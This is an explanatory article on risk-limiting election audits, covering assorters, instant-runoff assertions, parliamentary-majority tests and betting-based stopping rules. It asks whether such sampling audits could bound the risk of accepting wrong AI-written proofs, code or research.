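# Risk-limiting election audits as a model for checking AI-written proofs, code and research

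## What a risk-limiting audit promises, and the question for AI work

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result after machines have counted the votes. Officials draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand, and keep drawing until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The procedure limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner. As long as the paper ballots are trustworthy, that limit holds whatever went wrong with the machine count, such as a software bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud.

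Suppose a county holds a contest between two candidates, Ames and Boyd. Voters mark 100,000 paper ballots, and scanners report 52,000 votes for Ames and 48,000 for Boyd. The scanners might be wrong. The county could count the ballots again by hand, which is possible but slow for a single contest. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes a hand count of 7,105 ballots in Santa Cruz County that took a supervisor and four counters about three days, at 46 cents a ballot. At that rate, the same five people would need 42 working days to count the Ames and Boyd ballots, at a cost of $46,000. The county would also have other contests on the same ballots to check and a deadline for making the results official, so almost nobody recounts everything.

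The tally here is 52,000 votes for Ames and 48,000 for Boyd, and the outcome is that Ames won. A risk-limiting audit checks the outcome, and it will let a wrong tally through if the winner is right. If the scanners gave Ames 300 votes that belonged to Boyd, the true totals are 51,700 and 48,300, and Ames still won. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, treat this tolerance as a virtue, since nobody can expect a large count to be accurate to the last ballot. We can call this kind of checking outcome-focused verification, because both the effort and the guarantee concern whether the conclusion is right, not how many errors were made in reaching it.

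The margin, written μ, is how much error the conclusion can absorb. Ames leads by 4,000 votes out of 100,000 ballots, so μ is 4 percent. Some kinds of error use up the margin faster than others, as *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (Stark, 2008) shows with a smaller example. If the contest was really a tie, misreading 2,000 Boyd ballots as Ames ballots would be enough to produce the reported lead, because each misreading takes a vote from Boyd and gives one to Ames. Producing the same lead would take 4,000 blank ballots misread as votes for Ames, or 4,000 Boyd ballots that the scanners skipped. Errors in Boyd's favour offset errors in Ames's, so only the net error counts.

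### The promise, stated exactly

Before drawing any ballots, officials choose a risk limit, α. Say it is 10 percent. The promise is then that if a full hand count would show a different winner, the procedure leads to that full hand count with probability at least 1 − α, here 90 percent. The result of the full count replaces the reported one. (A full hand count is the election version of a full check, meaning an examination of every item.)

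Karov and Naor put the same thing as an implication:

reported outcome ≠ outcome on the paper ⟹ Pr(the audit approves) ≤ α

The risk limit must hold for every possible set of ballots and every possible reported result. The probability comes only from the audit's random draw, so nobody has to estimate how often scanners fail or assume that errors are spread evenly. The same limit applies whether the error comes from a bug or from someone who rigged the count knowing the full procedure but not which ballots would be drawn.

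By design, a sample can confirm the reported outcome, but only a full hand count can overturn it. If Ames won, the worst that can happen is that officials count all 100,000 ballots unnecessarily and then announce that Ames won. An audit therefore cannot turn a right outcome into a wrong one, provided that the hand count is correct. Stark assumes that it is, and treats whatever the hand tally shows as the true outcome.

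In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn against the common mistake of reading the risk limit as the chance that the final result is wrong. If 10 of 1,000 contests have the wrong reported winner and all 1,000 are audited at a 10 percent risk limit, on average at most one wrong result goes uncorrected, so at most 0.1 percent of the final results are wrong. If 500 of the reported winners are wrong, up to 50 wrong results remain on average, or 5 percent. The risk limit is the same in both cases because it caps the chance that an audit leaves a wrong result uncorrected, however many reported results were wrong to begin with.

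A risk-limiting audit also does not promise to save effort. Hall and colleagues make this point with a deliberately crude proposal to count each contest in full with some fixed probability, regardless of what errors turn up. Rolling a ten-sided die and doing the full count on nine of the faces is a valid audit with a 10 percent risk limit, and it uses no statistics. But it is very inefficient, because it requires a full count nine times in ten even when the reported winner is right. Sampling lets auditors stop early in those cases.

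The saving can be very large. For an audit at 10 percent risk that reads sampled ballots without comparing each one to the machine's reading, Lindeman and Stark give an expected sample of 120 ballots when the winner truly has 60 percent of the vote, 480 at 55 percent, and 3,860 at 52 percent, Ames's share. These figures barely depend on how many people voted, so a statewide contest with the same vote shares needs about as many ballots as the county contest.

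### Why a fixed percentage does not do the job

The older kind of audit examines a fixed share of precincts, the small districts where people vote, and then stops. California has required a hand count of 1 percent of precincts since 1965. In a list compiled by Hall and colleagues, other states' percentages in 2009 ran as high as 10. Stark argues that no fixed percentage below 100 gives high confidence in every contest, and the Ames and Boyd county shows why.

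Suppose its ballots are divided into 200 precincts of 500, so that a 1 percent audit examines two precincts. Suppose also that in each of 21 precincts, the scanners gave Ames 100 votes that belonged to Boyd. Boyd then really won, by 50,100 to 49,900. The chance that both audited precincts come from the 179 clean ones is 179/200 × 178/199, or about 80 percent, and in that case the audit finds nothing wrong and Ames takes office. The audit is even less likely to catch errors concentrated in fewer precincts. If every ballot in just five precincts was for Boyd and the scanners gave them all to Ames, the audit would miss the problem 95 percent of the time.

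An error that large can go unnoticed in a single precinct. In Humboldt County, California, the election database silently dropped all 197 ballots in a batch. Hall and colleagues give this as a counterexample to a New Jersey law that let auditors assume that at most 20 percent of a precinct's votes had been miscounted. They reject the assumption as having no support in theory or evidence.

In a landslide, a fixed-percentage audit checks far more ballots than necessary. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1 percent of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 randomly drawn ballots could have confirmed that win at 10 percent risk, if the reported share was accurate. Auditing one percent of precincts would mean checking about 137,000 ballots.

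The handling of errors is a more serious problem than sample size. Most of the laws that Hall and colleagues reviewed made no provision for checking further, even after an audit found large errors. Tennessee's law did extend the count by another 3 percent of precincts, but if the discrepancies persisted, it only authorized officials to count more as they saw fit. In November 2008, Boulder County, Colorado, ran an audit that its designer called risk-limiting. The audit found errors in some contests but had no rule for what to do about them.

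### Where the method came from

Research before 2008 mostly asked how many precincts auditors must check to have a good chance of finding at least one error if the outcome is wrong. That question makes sense when a single error is alarming, but a few errors are normal with hand-marked ballots. People make faint or stray marks, so any sizable sample will turn up some disagreements between scanner and human. A rule based on finding one error then either sends officials to a full count over a minor disagreement or doesn't tell them what to do next. Hall and colleagues instead ask whether the audit would probably have found more error than it did if the outcome were wrong.

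In 2008, Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first procedure that answers it. The procedure starts by assuming that the reported outcome is wrong, and it confirms the outcome only when the sample makes that assumption hard to maintain. Otherwise, officials examine more precincts, up to all of them. The term "risk-limiting audit" was in use by September of that year, in a set of principles from the group ElectionAudits.org, and the American Statistical Association endorsed the definition.

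Three California counties tried the method on four contests in 2008, with a lenient risk limit of 25 percent. Contests with smaller margins generally required counting a larger share of the ballots. A Marin County measure with a margin of 5.1 percent and about 6,000 ballots required a hand count of 74 percent of them. Another Marin measure, with a margin of 19.1 percent and 121,295 ballots, required 3 percent. A Yolo County measure that passed by 51.4 percent still required 7 percent, because it was a smaller contest and the counters had to work through whole batches.

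Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and Rhode Island the second in 2020, according to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audits*. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report on American elections after the Russian intrusions of 2016, recommended that states make these audits mandatory before certifying results and put them in place within a decade. Announcing that state's first statewide audit in November 2026, the Texas Secretary of State said that 16 other states conduct similar ones, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* lists only seven states that required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, and 36 that required traditional audits. Some of the gap between 16 and seven probably comes from states such as Ohio and Oregon, where officials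 may choose a risk-limiting audit but don't have to.

### The question for AI work

AI systems now write proofs, code and research reports faster than people can check them. Much like the county, anyone who has to act on this work has a reported conclusion and too little time to go through all the detail beneath it. Can a checker who reads only a random sample of the work cap the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion?

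Karov and Naor have already adapted the method from elections to the census, in countries that allocate parliamentary seats by population. Their audit checks the allocation of seats by sampling households, and it takes the second reading of each household from the follow-up survey that many countries already run to test their census. Nobody is going to repeat a national census because a sample looked doubtful, so this audit, unlike an election audit, cannot correct a wrong outcome. It ends by reporting the level of risk at which the allocation would pass, which is still useful information.

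AI work comes in at least three forms, which could cause different problems for the method. The first is a proof, such as a 300-page proof of a new theorem. The outcome is that the theorem holds, and the natural item to draw is a step of the argument. A wrong constant on page 40 may be harmless, or everything after that page may depend on it. The second is a program, such as one that calculates a country's pensions. The outcome is that every pensioner receives the amount the law prescribes, but it isn't obvious whether to draw lines of code, functions or pensioners at random. The third is research, such as a study in which an AI system reads 50,000 patient records, labels each patient as recovered or not, and concludes that a drug works. These records look a lot like ballots, because a doctor can pull any one and reread it.

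Nobody appears to have published a risk-limiting audit of an AI-written proof or codebase, although related methods have been applied to AI-assisted financial auditing and to testing algorithms for fairness. Election auditors rely on several facts about ballots that they can usually take for granted. The claim that Ames won can be restated as a claim about an average over all the ballots. One ballot can change the result by only a limited amount. The paper ballots exist before the scanner reads them, and a full count is always possible. A proof, a program or a study may not meet every one of these requirements, so the comparison has to take them one at a time.

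## From an outcome to statements a sample can test

A random sample can estimate an average, so the auditor first has to restate "Ames won" as a claim about an average. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) shows how to do this for most voting rules. The method is called SHANGRLA, after the initials of the title.

The method gives every ballot a number. In the contest between Ames and Boyd, a vote for Ames scores 1, a vote for Boyd scores 0, and a ballot that is blank or marked for both scores 1/2. Stark calls such a scoring rule an assorter. Each Ames ballot is half a point above 1/2, each Boyd ballot is half a point below it, and the other ballots don't affect whether the average is above 1/2. Ames therefore won if and only if the average score over all the ballots is greater than 1/2. The statement that the average is greater than 1/2 is called an assertion.

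If ten ballots include five for Ames, three for Boyd, one blank and one marked for both, the scores add up to 5 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 6, so the average is 0.6 and Ames won. The margin is two votes out of ten, or 20 percent, which is twice the average minus one. In the county, an average of 0.52 likewise gives the margin of 4 percent. If a scanner had misread one of the Boyd ballots as a vote for Ames, the true count would be four votes each and the true average exactly 1/2, so the assertion would be false and Ames would not have won.

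The audit starts by assuming that the reported winner lost, which now means assuming that the average is 1/2 or less. The test uses only the list of scores and works the same way for any voting rule. Auditing a new kind of election only requires finding the right assorters.

### Other thresholds and more candidates

Suppose a tax measure needs more than two-thirds of the valid votes. If a yes vote scored 1, the average would exceed 1/2 as soon as the measure had a simple majority. Stark instead gives a yes vote a score of 1/(2f), where f is the required share, so a yes vote scores 3/4 when f is two-thirds. A no vote scores 0 and an invalid ballot scores 1/2. With six yes votes, three no votes and one blank, the measure has exactly two-thirds of the valid votes. The scores add up to 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, so the average is exactly 1/2 and the measure fails. With seven yes votes, two no votes and one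 blank, the average is 0.575 and the measure passes.

This works for any number of ballots. If a share q of the ballots are valid and a share p of those are yes votes, the average is

pq/(2f) + (1 − q)/2,

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when p is greater than f.

Assorters also work for elections in which voters give candidates points. If voters can give each candidate at most 3 points, a ballot that gives Ames 3 and Boyd 1 has a score of (3 − 1 + 3)/6, or 5/6. The formula subtracts Boyd's points from Ames's, adds the maximum, and divides by twice the maximum, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

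With more than two candidates, one average is not enough. If Ames ran against Boyd, Cole and Diaz, the audit needs three assertions, one for each opponent Ames had to beat. In general, a contest with K winners among C candidates needs K × (C − K) assertions, so an election that fills three council seats from seven candidates needs 12. The auditor reads each sampled ballot once and scores it for each of the 12 assertions. The audit can stop early only after confirming all 12.

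Stark shows that an audit can test many assertions without demanding stronger evidence for each. Statisticians usually make that adjustment when they test many claims at once, because every extra test adds another chance of wrongly accepting a claim. But if Cole beat Ames, the audit can approve Ames only by confirming the false assertion that Ames beat Cole, and the chance of that is at most α. Having to confirm other assertions as well cannot make this more likely. The extra assertions do make it more likely that a correct result will go to a full count, because the audit needs enough evidence for every one of them.

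### When the assertions prove more than the outcome needs

In all of these contests, the assertions are true exactly when the reported winners really won. Instant-runoff voting is harder. Voters rank the candidates, and officials count the first choices and eliminate whoever has the fewest. They pass each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice still in the race, and repeat until one candidate is left.

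The obvious audit checks every elimination, but this can waste a great deal of work. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give an example with three candidates, here called Ames, Boyd and Cole:

| Ranking on the ballot | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Ames, Boyd, Cole | 10,000 |
| Boyd, Ames, Cole | 6,000 |
| Cole, Ames, Boyd | 5,999 |

Officials eliminate Cole first, by a single vote, and only a full count can confirm a gap that small. But the gap doesn't affect who wins. Whether officials first eliminate Cole or the candidate one vote ahead, that candidate's ballots pass to Ames, who wins easily.

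The audit can ignore the order of elimination and compare Ames's lowest possible total with Boyd's highest. Ames has 10,000 first choices, and that total cannot fall while Ames is in the race. Only 6,000 ballots rank Boyd above Ames, so Boyd cannot have more than 6,000 votes while Ames remains. Ames therefore cannot be eliminated before Boyd or, by the same argument, before Cole. To turn the first comparison into an assertion, the auditor scores a ballot 1 if it ranks Ames first, 0 if it ranks Boyd above Ames, and 1/2 otherwise. At a 5 percent risk limit, confirming both assertions should take about 98 ballots.

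If assertions like these are true, Ames won, but Ames can also win when they are false. Another of the paper's examples has four candidates and 27,000 ballots. Ames has 10,000 first choices and beats Boyd in the last round by 15,500 to 11,500. But the assertion about Boyd is false, because the 11,500 ballots that rank Boyd above Ames outnumber Ames's first choices. An audit that relied on it would almost certainly end in a hand count of all 27,000 ballots, which would confirm that Ames won. A poor choice of assertions creates extra work, but it doesn't make the audit more likely to approve a wrong winner.

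The RAIRE algorithm uses the machine's record of each ballot to search through the elimination orders in which somebody else wins, and finds the assertions that should rule them all out with the fewest ballots checked. One such assertion is that Ames beats Boyd once the other two are out. For the 27,000 ballots, Blom and colleagues expect this audit to need about 270 ballots, compared with 6,750 for checking the whole elimination order.

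*You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 pilot of this method on the mail ballots from San Francisco's district attorney race. Four candidates can be eliminated in 24 orders, 18 of which end with someone other than the reported winner. Eleven assertions ruled out all 18, and a sample of 200 ballots confirmed them with a measured risk of 0.3 percent. The pilot tested the procedure and not the election result, because Suzy Loftus won the mail ballots but Chesa Boudin won the race.

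The pilot's software also drew every elimination order as a branch of a tree and marked the assertion that ruled it out. Observers could therefore check that the assertions, if true, left no other possible winner, without trusting the program that had chosen them. AI work would need the same safeguard if the AI system proposed the assertions itself. Sampling can show only that the assertions are probably true, so someone also has to check in full that the conclusion follows from them.

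RAIRE uses the machine's records to choose its assertions, so errors in those records can lead to a poor choice. In *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023), Ek, Stark and colleagues simulated audits of Strathfield, an Australian contest with 46,644 ballots. They swapped candidates' names in the machine records so that the reported elimination order was wrong but the winner was still right. When the swap moved the runner-up earlier in that order, RAIRE needed about 46,500 ballots on average, almost a full count.

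AWAIRE needed about 9,800 ballots without using the machine records. It lists the conditions that would have to hold for each elimination order with a different winner, and it rules out an order when the sample refutes any one of them. As the sample grows, it puts more weight on whichever condition looks easiest to refute. With accurate records, RAIRE needed between 7,300 and 7,900 ballots, so AWAIRE's protection against bad records requires roughly a quarter to a third more ballots.

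The number of possible elimination orders limits how many candidates AWAIRE can handle. Even six candidates can be eliminated in 720 different orders, and the first version could handle no more than six. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) raised this limit to 55, partly by testing conditions that rule out many orders at once.

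### Confirming at least r of W results

Some outcomes depend on many separate contests. India's lower house has 543 separately elected seats, and a party needs 272 for a majority. In 2014 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 282, so it would still have had a majority even if up to ten of those results were wrong. In *Auditing Indian Elections*, Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019) proposed auditing the majority directly and sketched a test for it. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) developed a more efficient test and ran simulations.

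Suppose the party reportedly won W seats and needs r for a majority. The reported majority is wrong only if the party really lost at least W − r + 1 of those seats, which for the BJP is 11. The audit therefore has to show that no group of 11 of those seats consists entirely of losses.

For each seat, the auditors keep a running measure of the evidence. It starts at 1 and tends to rise as they draw ballots that support the reported winner. With a risk limit α of 5 percent, they can confirm a seat on its own when its value reaches 1/α, which is 20. If the seat had several losing candidates, the auditors keep a value for each and use the smallest as the value for the seat.

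To test whether the party lost every seat in a group of 11, Freestone and colleagues multiply the 11 values together. If the party did lose them all, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. There are far too many groups of 11 to test separately, but the auditors need only the product of the 11 smallest values. If that product reaches 20, every other group's product has too.

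Suppose a party reportedly won all five seats in a parliament and needs three for a majority. The seats' evidence values are 0.8, 4, 7, 15 and 40. Only one seat has reached 20, and the evidence for the weakest seat leans slightly against the reported result. But W − r + 1 is 3, and the product of the three smallest values is 22.4, which is above 20, so the audit can confirm the majority.

For the BJP, if the 11 weakest seats had equal values, each would need to reach only about 1.3. The requirement is this low because of the spare seats. If the party had won exactly 272, W − r + 1 would be 1, and every seat would have to reach 20 by itself.

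Auditors can validly multiply the values because each seat has its own ballots. In AWAIRE, they test many facts on the same ballots, so a misleading run of draws could inflate all the evidence values at once. Ek and colleagues therefore average the values.

The method of combining the evidence greatly affects how many ballots auditors must check. Under the older formula that Mohanty and colleagues used, the product of 11 values would have to reach about 23,000,000 instead of 20. Freestone and colleagues calculate that this would take roughly 5.7 times as many ballots.

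#### Choosing where to draw the next ballot

The product depends on the weakest seats, so auditors can save effort by drawing ballots only from those. Freestone and colleagues call this the greedy scheme. It works badly if the party really lost some of the seats, because the evidence that it won those seats stays weak however many ballots the auditors read, and they keep drawing from them.

The filtered scheme deals with this by using the ballots drawn so far to estimate the probability that the party truly won each seat. When the estimate for a seat falls to 1 percent or less, the auditors stop drawing there and draw from other seats to increase the other values in the product. The estimate can be badly wrong without weakening the risk limit, because it affects only where the auditors draw next and depends only on ballots they have already seen. A third scheme combines the two.

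The researchers tested these schemes on the 2014 results at a 5 percent risk limit. Voters cast about 282 million ballots in the 282 seats the BJP won. Confirming every seat took about 250 million ballots, while most of the schemes for confirming the majority needed only a few hundred thousand. The paper bases its claim of an almost thousandfold saving on this comparison.

That comparison overstates the savings. In the every-seat simulation, auditors draw from all 282 seats in each round until they have confirmed the last one, so a single very close seat keeps them counting everywhere. The closest seat had a margin of about 0.04 percent, but the median margin was about 17 percent, and a few hundred ballots should be enough to confirm a seat like that. Auditors who left each seat once they had confirmed it would need far fewer than 250 million ballots. The paper also simulates a better benchmark,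 an audit that starts with the 272 seats with the largest reported margins and tries to confirm each of them. That audit took around 5 million ballots, so auditing the majority still reduces the number of ballots by a factor of about ten.

The researchers then made some of the reported results false by swapping the votes of the winner and runner-up in the BJP's closest seats. With five false seats, the strictest greedy scheme's sample grew from about 400,000 ballots to 3.8 million. The filtered schemes did best in this case. When every reported result was true, the most efficient scheme was a greedy one that drew from three extra seats as a precaution.

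The method has limits even in politics. If parties negotiate a coalition only after the election, nobody knows which majority to audit while the ballots are still available, so Freestone and colleagues recommend auditing the individual seats instead. Confirming a majority also doesn't confirm that any particular member of parliament won.

The test works for any r, not only for majorities. Its general form comes from research on whether an effect is real in at least r of several studies, known as replication research. It could therefore help check an AI-written review that concludes a drug works because it helped patients in at least 8 of 12 hospitals. It saves no work when a conclusion needs all its parts, because then r equals W.

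### What the outcome must look like

This kind of audit works only if the outcome follows from a list of averages that each pass a threshold, and if there is a known limit on how much any single item can contribute to an average. Stark calls this limit "key to auditing". In the county, an unread ballot can score no lower than 0, so it can lower the average only slightly. Reversing Ames's lead of 4,000 votes would therefore take thousands of misread ballots, and a random sample would probably include some of them.

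Suppose instead that one ballot could carry 5,000 votes. If the scanners missed one such ballot for Boyd, Boyd really won by 1,000 votes. A sample of 3,860 ballots, the expected size for a contest this close, would include that ballot less than 4 percent of the time. The auditors would have to read 90,000 of the 100,000 ballots to have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

The study of 50,000 patient records can meet this requirement, at least if its conclusion is that the recovery rate was higher with the drug than without it. Each record adds at most one recovery to one of the two groups. "Every pensioner receives the right amount" is a different kind of claim, because one wrong payment makes it false. A proof has the same difficulty, since a single invalid step can leave the theorem unproved.

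## The stopping rule and why it bounds the risk

Once the auditor has restated "Ames won" as a claim about an average, they must decide when to stop drawing ballots. One way is to treat the audit as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each ballot that Ames is ahead, at odds that would be fair if the contest were tied. If the gambler makes a lot of money at those odds, that is strong evidence that Ames won.

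Before each draw, the gambler chooses a number λ between 0 and 2 that sets the size of the bet. The ballot then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(X − 1/2),

where X is the ballot's score and 1/2 is the average score in a tie. A vote for Ames scores 1, so it multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2. A vote for Boyd scores 0 and multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a blank ballot changes nothing. Because λ is at most 2, the gambler can never lose more than everything. As with the evidence values for India's seats, the audit confirms Ames when the wealth reaches 1/α, or $20 for a risk limit of 5 percent.

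Suppose the scanners reported 55 percent for Ames, and the gambler sets λ to 0.2, which means betting a tenth of the current wealth each time. The first six draws might go like this:

| Draw | Ballot | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | 1.1 | $1.10 |
| 2 | Ames | 1.1 | $1.21 |
| 3 | Boyd | 0.9 | $1.09 |
| 4 | Blank | 1 | $1.09 |
| 5 | Ames | 1.1 | $1.20 |
| 6 | Boyd | 0.9 | $1.08 |

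One ballot for each candidate leaves the gambler slightly poorer, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so the gambler makes money only from a steady surplus of Ames ballots. With 335 ballots for Ames and 273 for Boyd, the gambler would have about $24 and the audit would stop. If the same 608 ballots had split evenly, the gambler would have about 5 cents left.

### Why a wrong outcome rarely reaches $20

Suppose that Ames did not win. The average score is then 1/2 or less, so every bet is fair at best, and the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a supermartingale. Now let the gambler quit on reaching $20. Quitting is the same as betting nothing from then on, so the average final wealth, taken over all the ways the draws could turn out, is still at most $1. The final wealth is at least $20 whenever the gambler got that far, and it is never negative. If P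 is the chance of getting that far, then

20 × P ≤ average final wealth ≤ 1,

and P is at most 1/20. With 1/α in place of 20, the same steps show that P is at most α, which is the risk limit. This result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, points out that it gives a much simpler proof than the one that statisticians originally used for this kind of test.

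P is the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $20, so the auditor can check the wealth after every ballot. An ordinary significance test limits the chance of error to 5 percent at a single sample size, chosen in advance. If the auditor repeated that test after every ballot, a wrong outcome would get another chance to pass each time, and in a tied contest it would eventually pass if the draws went on long enough.

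The proof also holds if the gambler changes λ between draws, as long as the choice depends only on ballots already drawn. Officials can stop sampling at any time and count every ballot instead. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) notes that this cannot increase the risk, because a full count corrects a wrong outcome. In Stark's experience, a full count is cheaper once the sample would reach 5 to 15 percent of the ballots.

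If auditors don't put each ballot back after reading it, the odds have to change as they go. Suppose a tied contest had ten ballots, with scores adding up to 5, and the first three draws were all for Ames. The other seven scores would add up to 2 and average 2/7, so the gambler would subtract 2/7 from the next score instead of 1/2. Another Ames ballot would be less likely in a tie than before, so it would pay more.

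A contest with several assertions needs a separate gambler for each, all betting on the same ballots. Each gambler can keep the same $20 target, because a wrong outcome can pass only if the gambler betting on a false assertion also reaches $20. The workload depends mainly on the assertion with the smallest margin. Blom and colleagues estimate the sample size for the whole audit as the largest expected sample size for any one assertion.

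### BRAVO and the price of a small margin

The choice of λ affects only how long the audit takes. A good choice is the λ that makes the gambler's wealth grow fastest over many draws, which is λ = 2μ if Ames's true margin is μ. Betting everything when Ames is ahead gives the highest average wealth after the next draw, but the first Boyd ballot would leave the gambler with nothing, and the audit could never confirm Ames.

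Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) turned this into BRAVO, a procedure for polling audits, in which auditors read the sampled ballots without looking at the machine's record of each one. BRAVO uses the *reported* margin to set the bet, so a 10-point lead gives the λ of 0.2 in the example. The gambler's wealth then equals the probability of drawing exactly these ballots if the reported shares are right, divided by the probability of drawing them in a tie. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in 1945 that no other test valid at every look needs fewer draws on average when the reported shares are exactly right.

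The expected number of draws follows from how fast the wealth grows. With BRAVO's bet, an Ames ballot multiplies the wealth by 1 + μ and a Boyd ballot multiplies it by 1 − μ. If there are no blank ballots, the logarithm of the wealth rises on each draw by an average of

½(1 + μ) ln(1 + μ) + ½(1 − μ) ln(1 − μ) ≈ μ²/2.

The logarithm of the wealth has to rise by ln(1/α), so the audit needs about 2 ln(1/α)/μ² ballots. For a 5 percent risk limit, that is roughly 6/μ². A slightly more exact calculation adds ½ ln(1 + μ) to the rise, because the last ballot usually takes the wealth a little past the target. The table compares this calculation with the averages from Stark's simulations of BRAVO.

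| Reported and true margin | Expected ballots, calculated | Average in Stark's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 149 |
| 10 points | 608 | 598 |
| 4 points | 3,768 | 3,590 |
| 2 points | 15,027 | 14,930 |
| 1 point | 60,013 | 58,266 |

A margin ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many ballots. Tightening the risk limit from 5 percent to 1 percent adds only about 54 percent to the sample. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, say that the large samples needed at margins below 1 point lead many officials to prefer comparison audits, whose sample size grows only as 1/μ, where μ is the margin.

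Most contests are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 statewide presidential contests between 1992 and 2008. But officials who want to finish in one round have to plan for more than the expected number. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a 5-point margin requires about 2,400 ballots on average at a 5 percent risk limit, and a first sample two to four times that size gives roughly a 90 percent chance of finishing without a second.

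### When BRAVO stalls, and how ALPHA avoids it

BRAVO can do badly when the reported winner is right but the reported shares are wrong. Suppose the scanners in the county gave Ames 1,000 votes that belonged to Boyd. They reported 52 percent for Ames, and the true share is 51 percent, so Ames still won by 2,000 votes. BRAVO bets on a 4-point margin when the true margin is 2 points. The average growth of the logarithm is then

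0.51 × ln 1.04 + 0.49 × ln 0.96,

which is zero to six decimal places. The wealth has no tendency to rise, and the audit will probably end in a full count.

Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, explains in *ClipAudit* (2017) that BRAVO in effect tests whether the true shares are closer to the reported ones or to a tie. If the scanners report 70 percent for the winner and the true share is 60, the truth is closer to a tie under BRAVO's test. BRAVO would then probably count all 50,000 ballots in Rivest's example, even though the winner leads by 20 points. Its guarantee is still about the outcome, since a wrong reported share cannot raise the risk above α. But the number of ballots it counts depends on the tally's accuracy, which an outcome-focused audit is supposed to be able to ignore.

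An auditor can make the audit less likely to stall by betting on a slightly smaller share than the one reported. Lindeman and Stark's expected sample of 3,860 ballots for Ames, at a 10 percent risk limit, is based on betting on a share one percentage point lower. Betting on the reported share would reduce it to about 2,900 ballots, but the audit would stall more easily.

Stark's ALPHA instead estimates the share from the ballots already drawn. It treats the reported share as if it came from d earlier ballots and combines them with the real ones. If the reported share is 60 percent, d is 100, and 54 of the first 100 ballots are for Ames, the new estimate is (60 + 54)/200, or 57 percent. The next bet is the one BRAVO would make for a reported share of 57 percent. The estimate is always above 1/2, so the gambler never bets on Boyd. Ville's inequality still applies because each bet depends only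 on earlier ballots.

Stark simulated 1,000 audits of a contest in which the winner had 55 percent of the vote but the scanners reported 60 percent. ALPHA needed between 737 and 898 ballots on average, depending on d, while BRAVO passed 10 million draws in at least one run. When the reported share was exactly right, ALPHA needed more ballots than BRAVO. At a 10-point margin it needed 608 to 822 against BRAVO's 598, and at a 1-point margin it needed about 79,000 to 103,000 against 58,000. A large d reduces the difference but makes ALPHA slower to recover when the reported share is wrong.

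ALPHA also handles scores other than 0 and 1, such as the 3/4 assigned to a yes vote in a contest that needs a two-thirds majority. The scores only have to be non-negative and have a known maximum.

No single bet is best for every contest. In *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), Huang, Rivest and colleagues simulated contests with 20,000 ballots and let each audit sample up to 2,000 before a full count. When the winner had 52 percent of the vote, a version of BRAVO that bet on a 55 percent share drew 1,549 ballots on average, while ClipAudit, Rivest's alternative, drew 1,630. When the winner had 70 percent, BRAVO drew 85 on average and ClipAudit drew 45. The researchers think practical matters, such as how a county stores its ballots, will often make more difference than the choice among reasonable methods.

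### What the risk limit leaves out

Lindeman and Stark's warning about misreading the risk limit matters most for outcomes that an audit accepted after checking only a sample, because the chance that such an outcome is wrong can be far higher than α.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 research conclusions, 900 of them wrong, and each goes through an audit with a 5 percent risk limit. Up to 45 wrong conclusions would pass after only a sample of the evidence was checked. If all 100 right ones also passed this way, 45 of the 145 accepted conclusions, or 31 percent, would be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been wrong, the figure would be about 0.05 percent. In the first case, full checks would correct the other 855 wrong conclusions, so the final error rate across all 1,000 would stay below 5 percent. But a reader who sees only the conclusions that passed on a sample would still face the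 31 percent error rate.

Using α to calculate the chance that an accepted outcome is wrong therefore requires a prior, a judgement made before the audit about how likely each possible true result is. In *A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections* (2012), Rivest and Shen proposed an audit that starts from a prior. Their neutral auditor first treats every possible tally as equally likely. After the auditor reads each ballot, a computer fills in the unread ballots thousands of times in ways that resemble the sample and works out who would win each time. The upset probability is the share of these simulated elections in which the reported winner loses, and the audit stops when it falls below a threshold such as 5 percent.

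For a polling audit, the simulation works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each candidate, plus one for each sampled vote. To fill in each unread ballot, the computer draws a ball at random and puts it back with another for the same candidate.

A Bayesian audit can stop much sooner than a risk-limiting audit. If 14 of the first 20 ballots are for Ames and 6 are for Boyd, the upset probability is about 3.9 percent, which is below the threshold. The gambler who bet on a 55 percent share would have only about $2. But in a tied contest, 20 random ballots include at least 14 for Ames about 5.8 percent of the time. The risk of a Bayesian audit would therefore exceed 5 percent after a single look at 20 ballots, and every later look would add to it.

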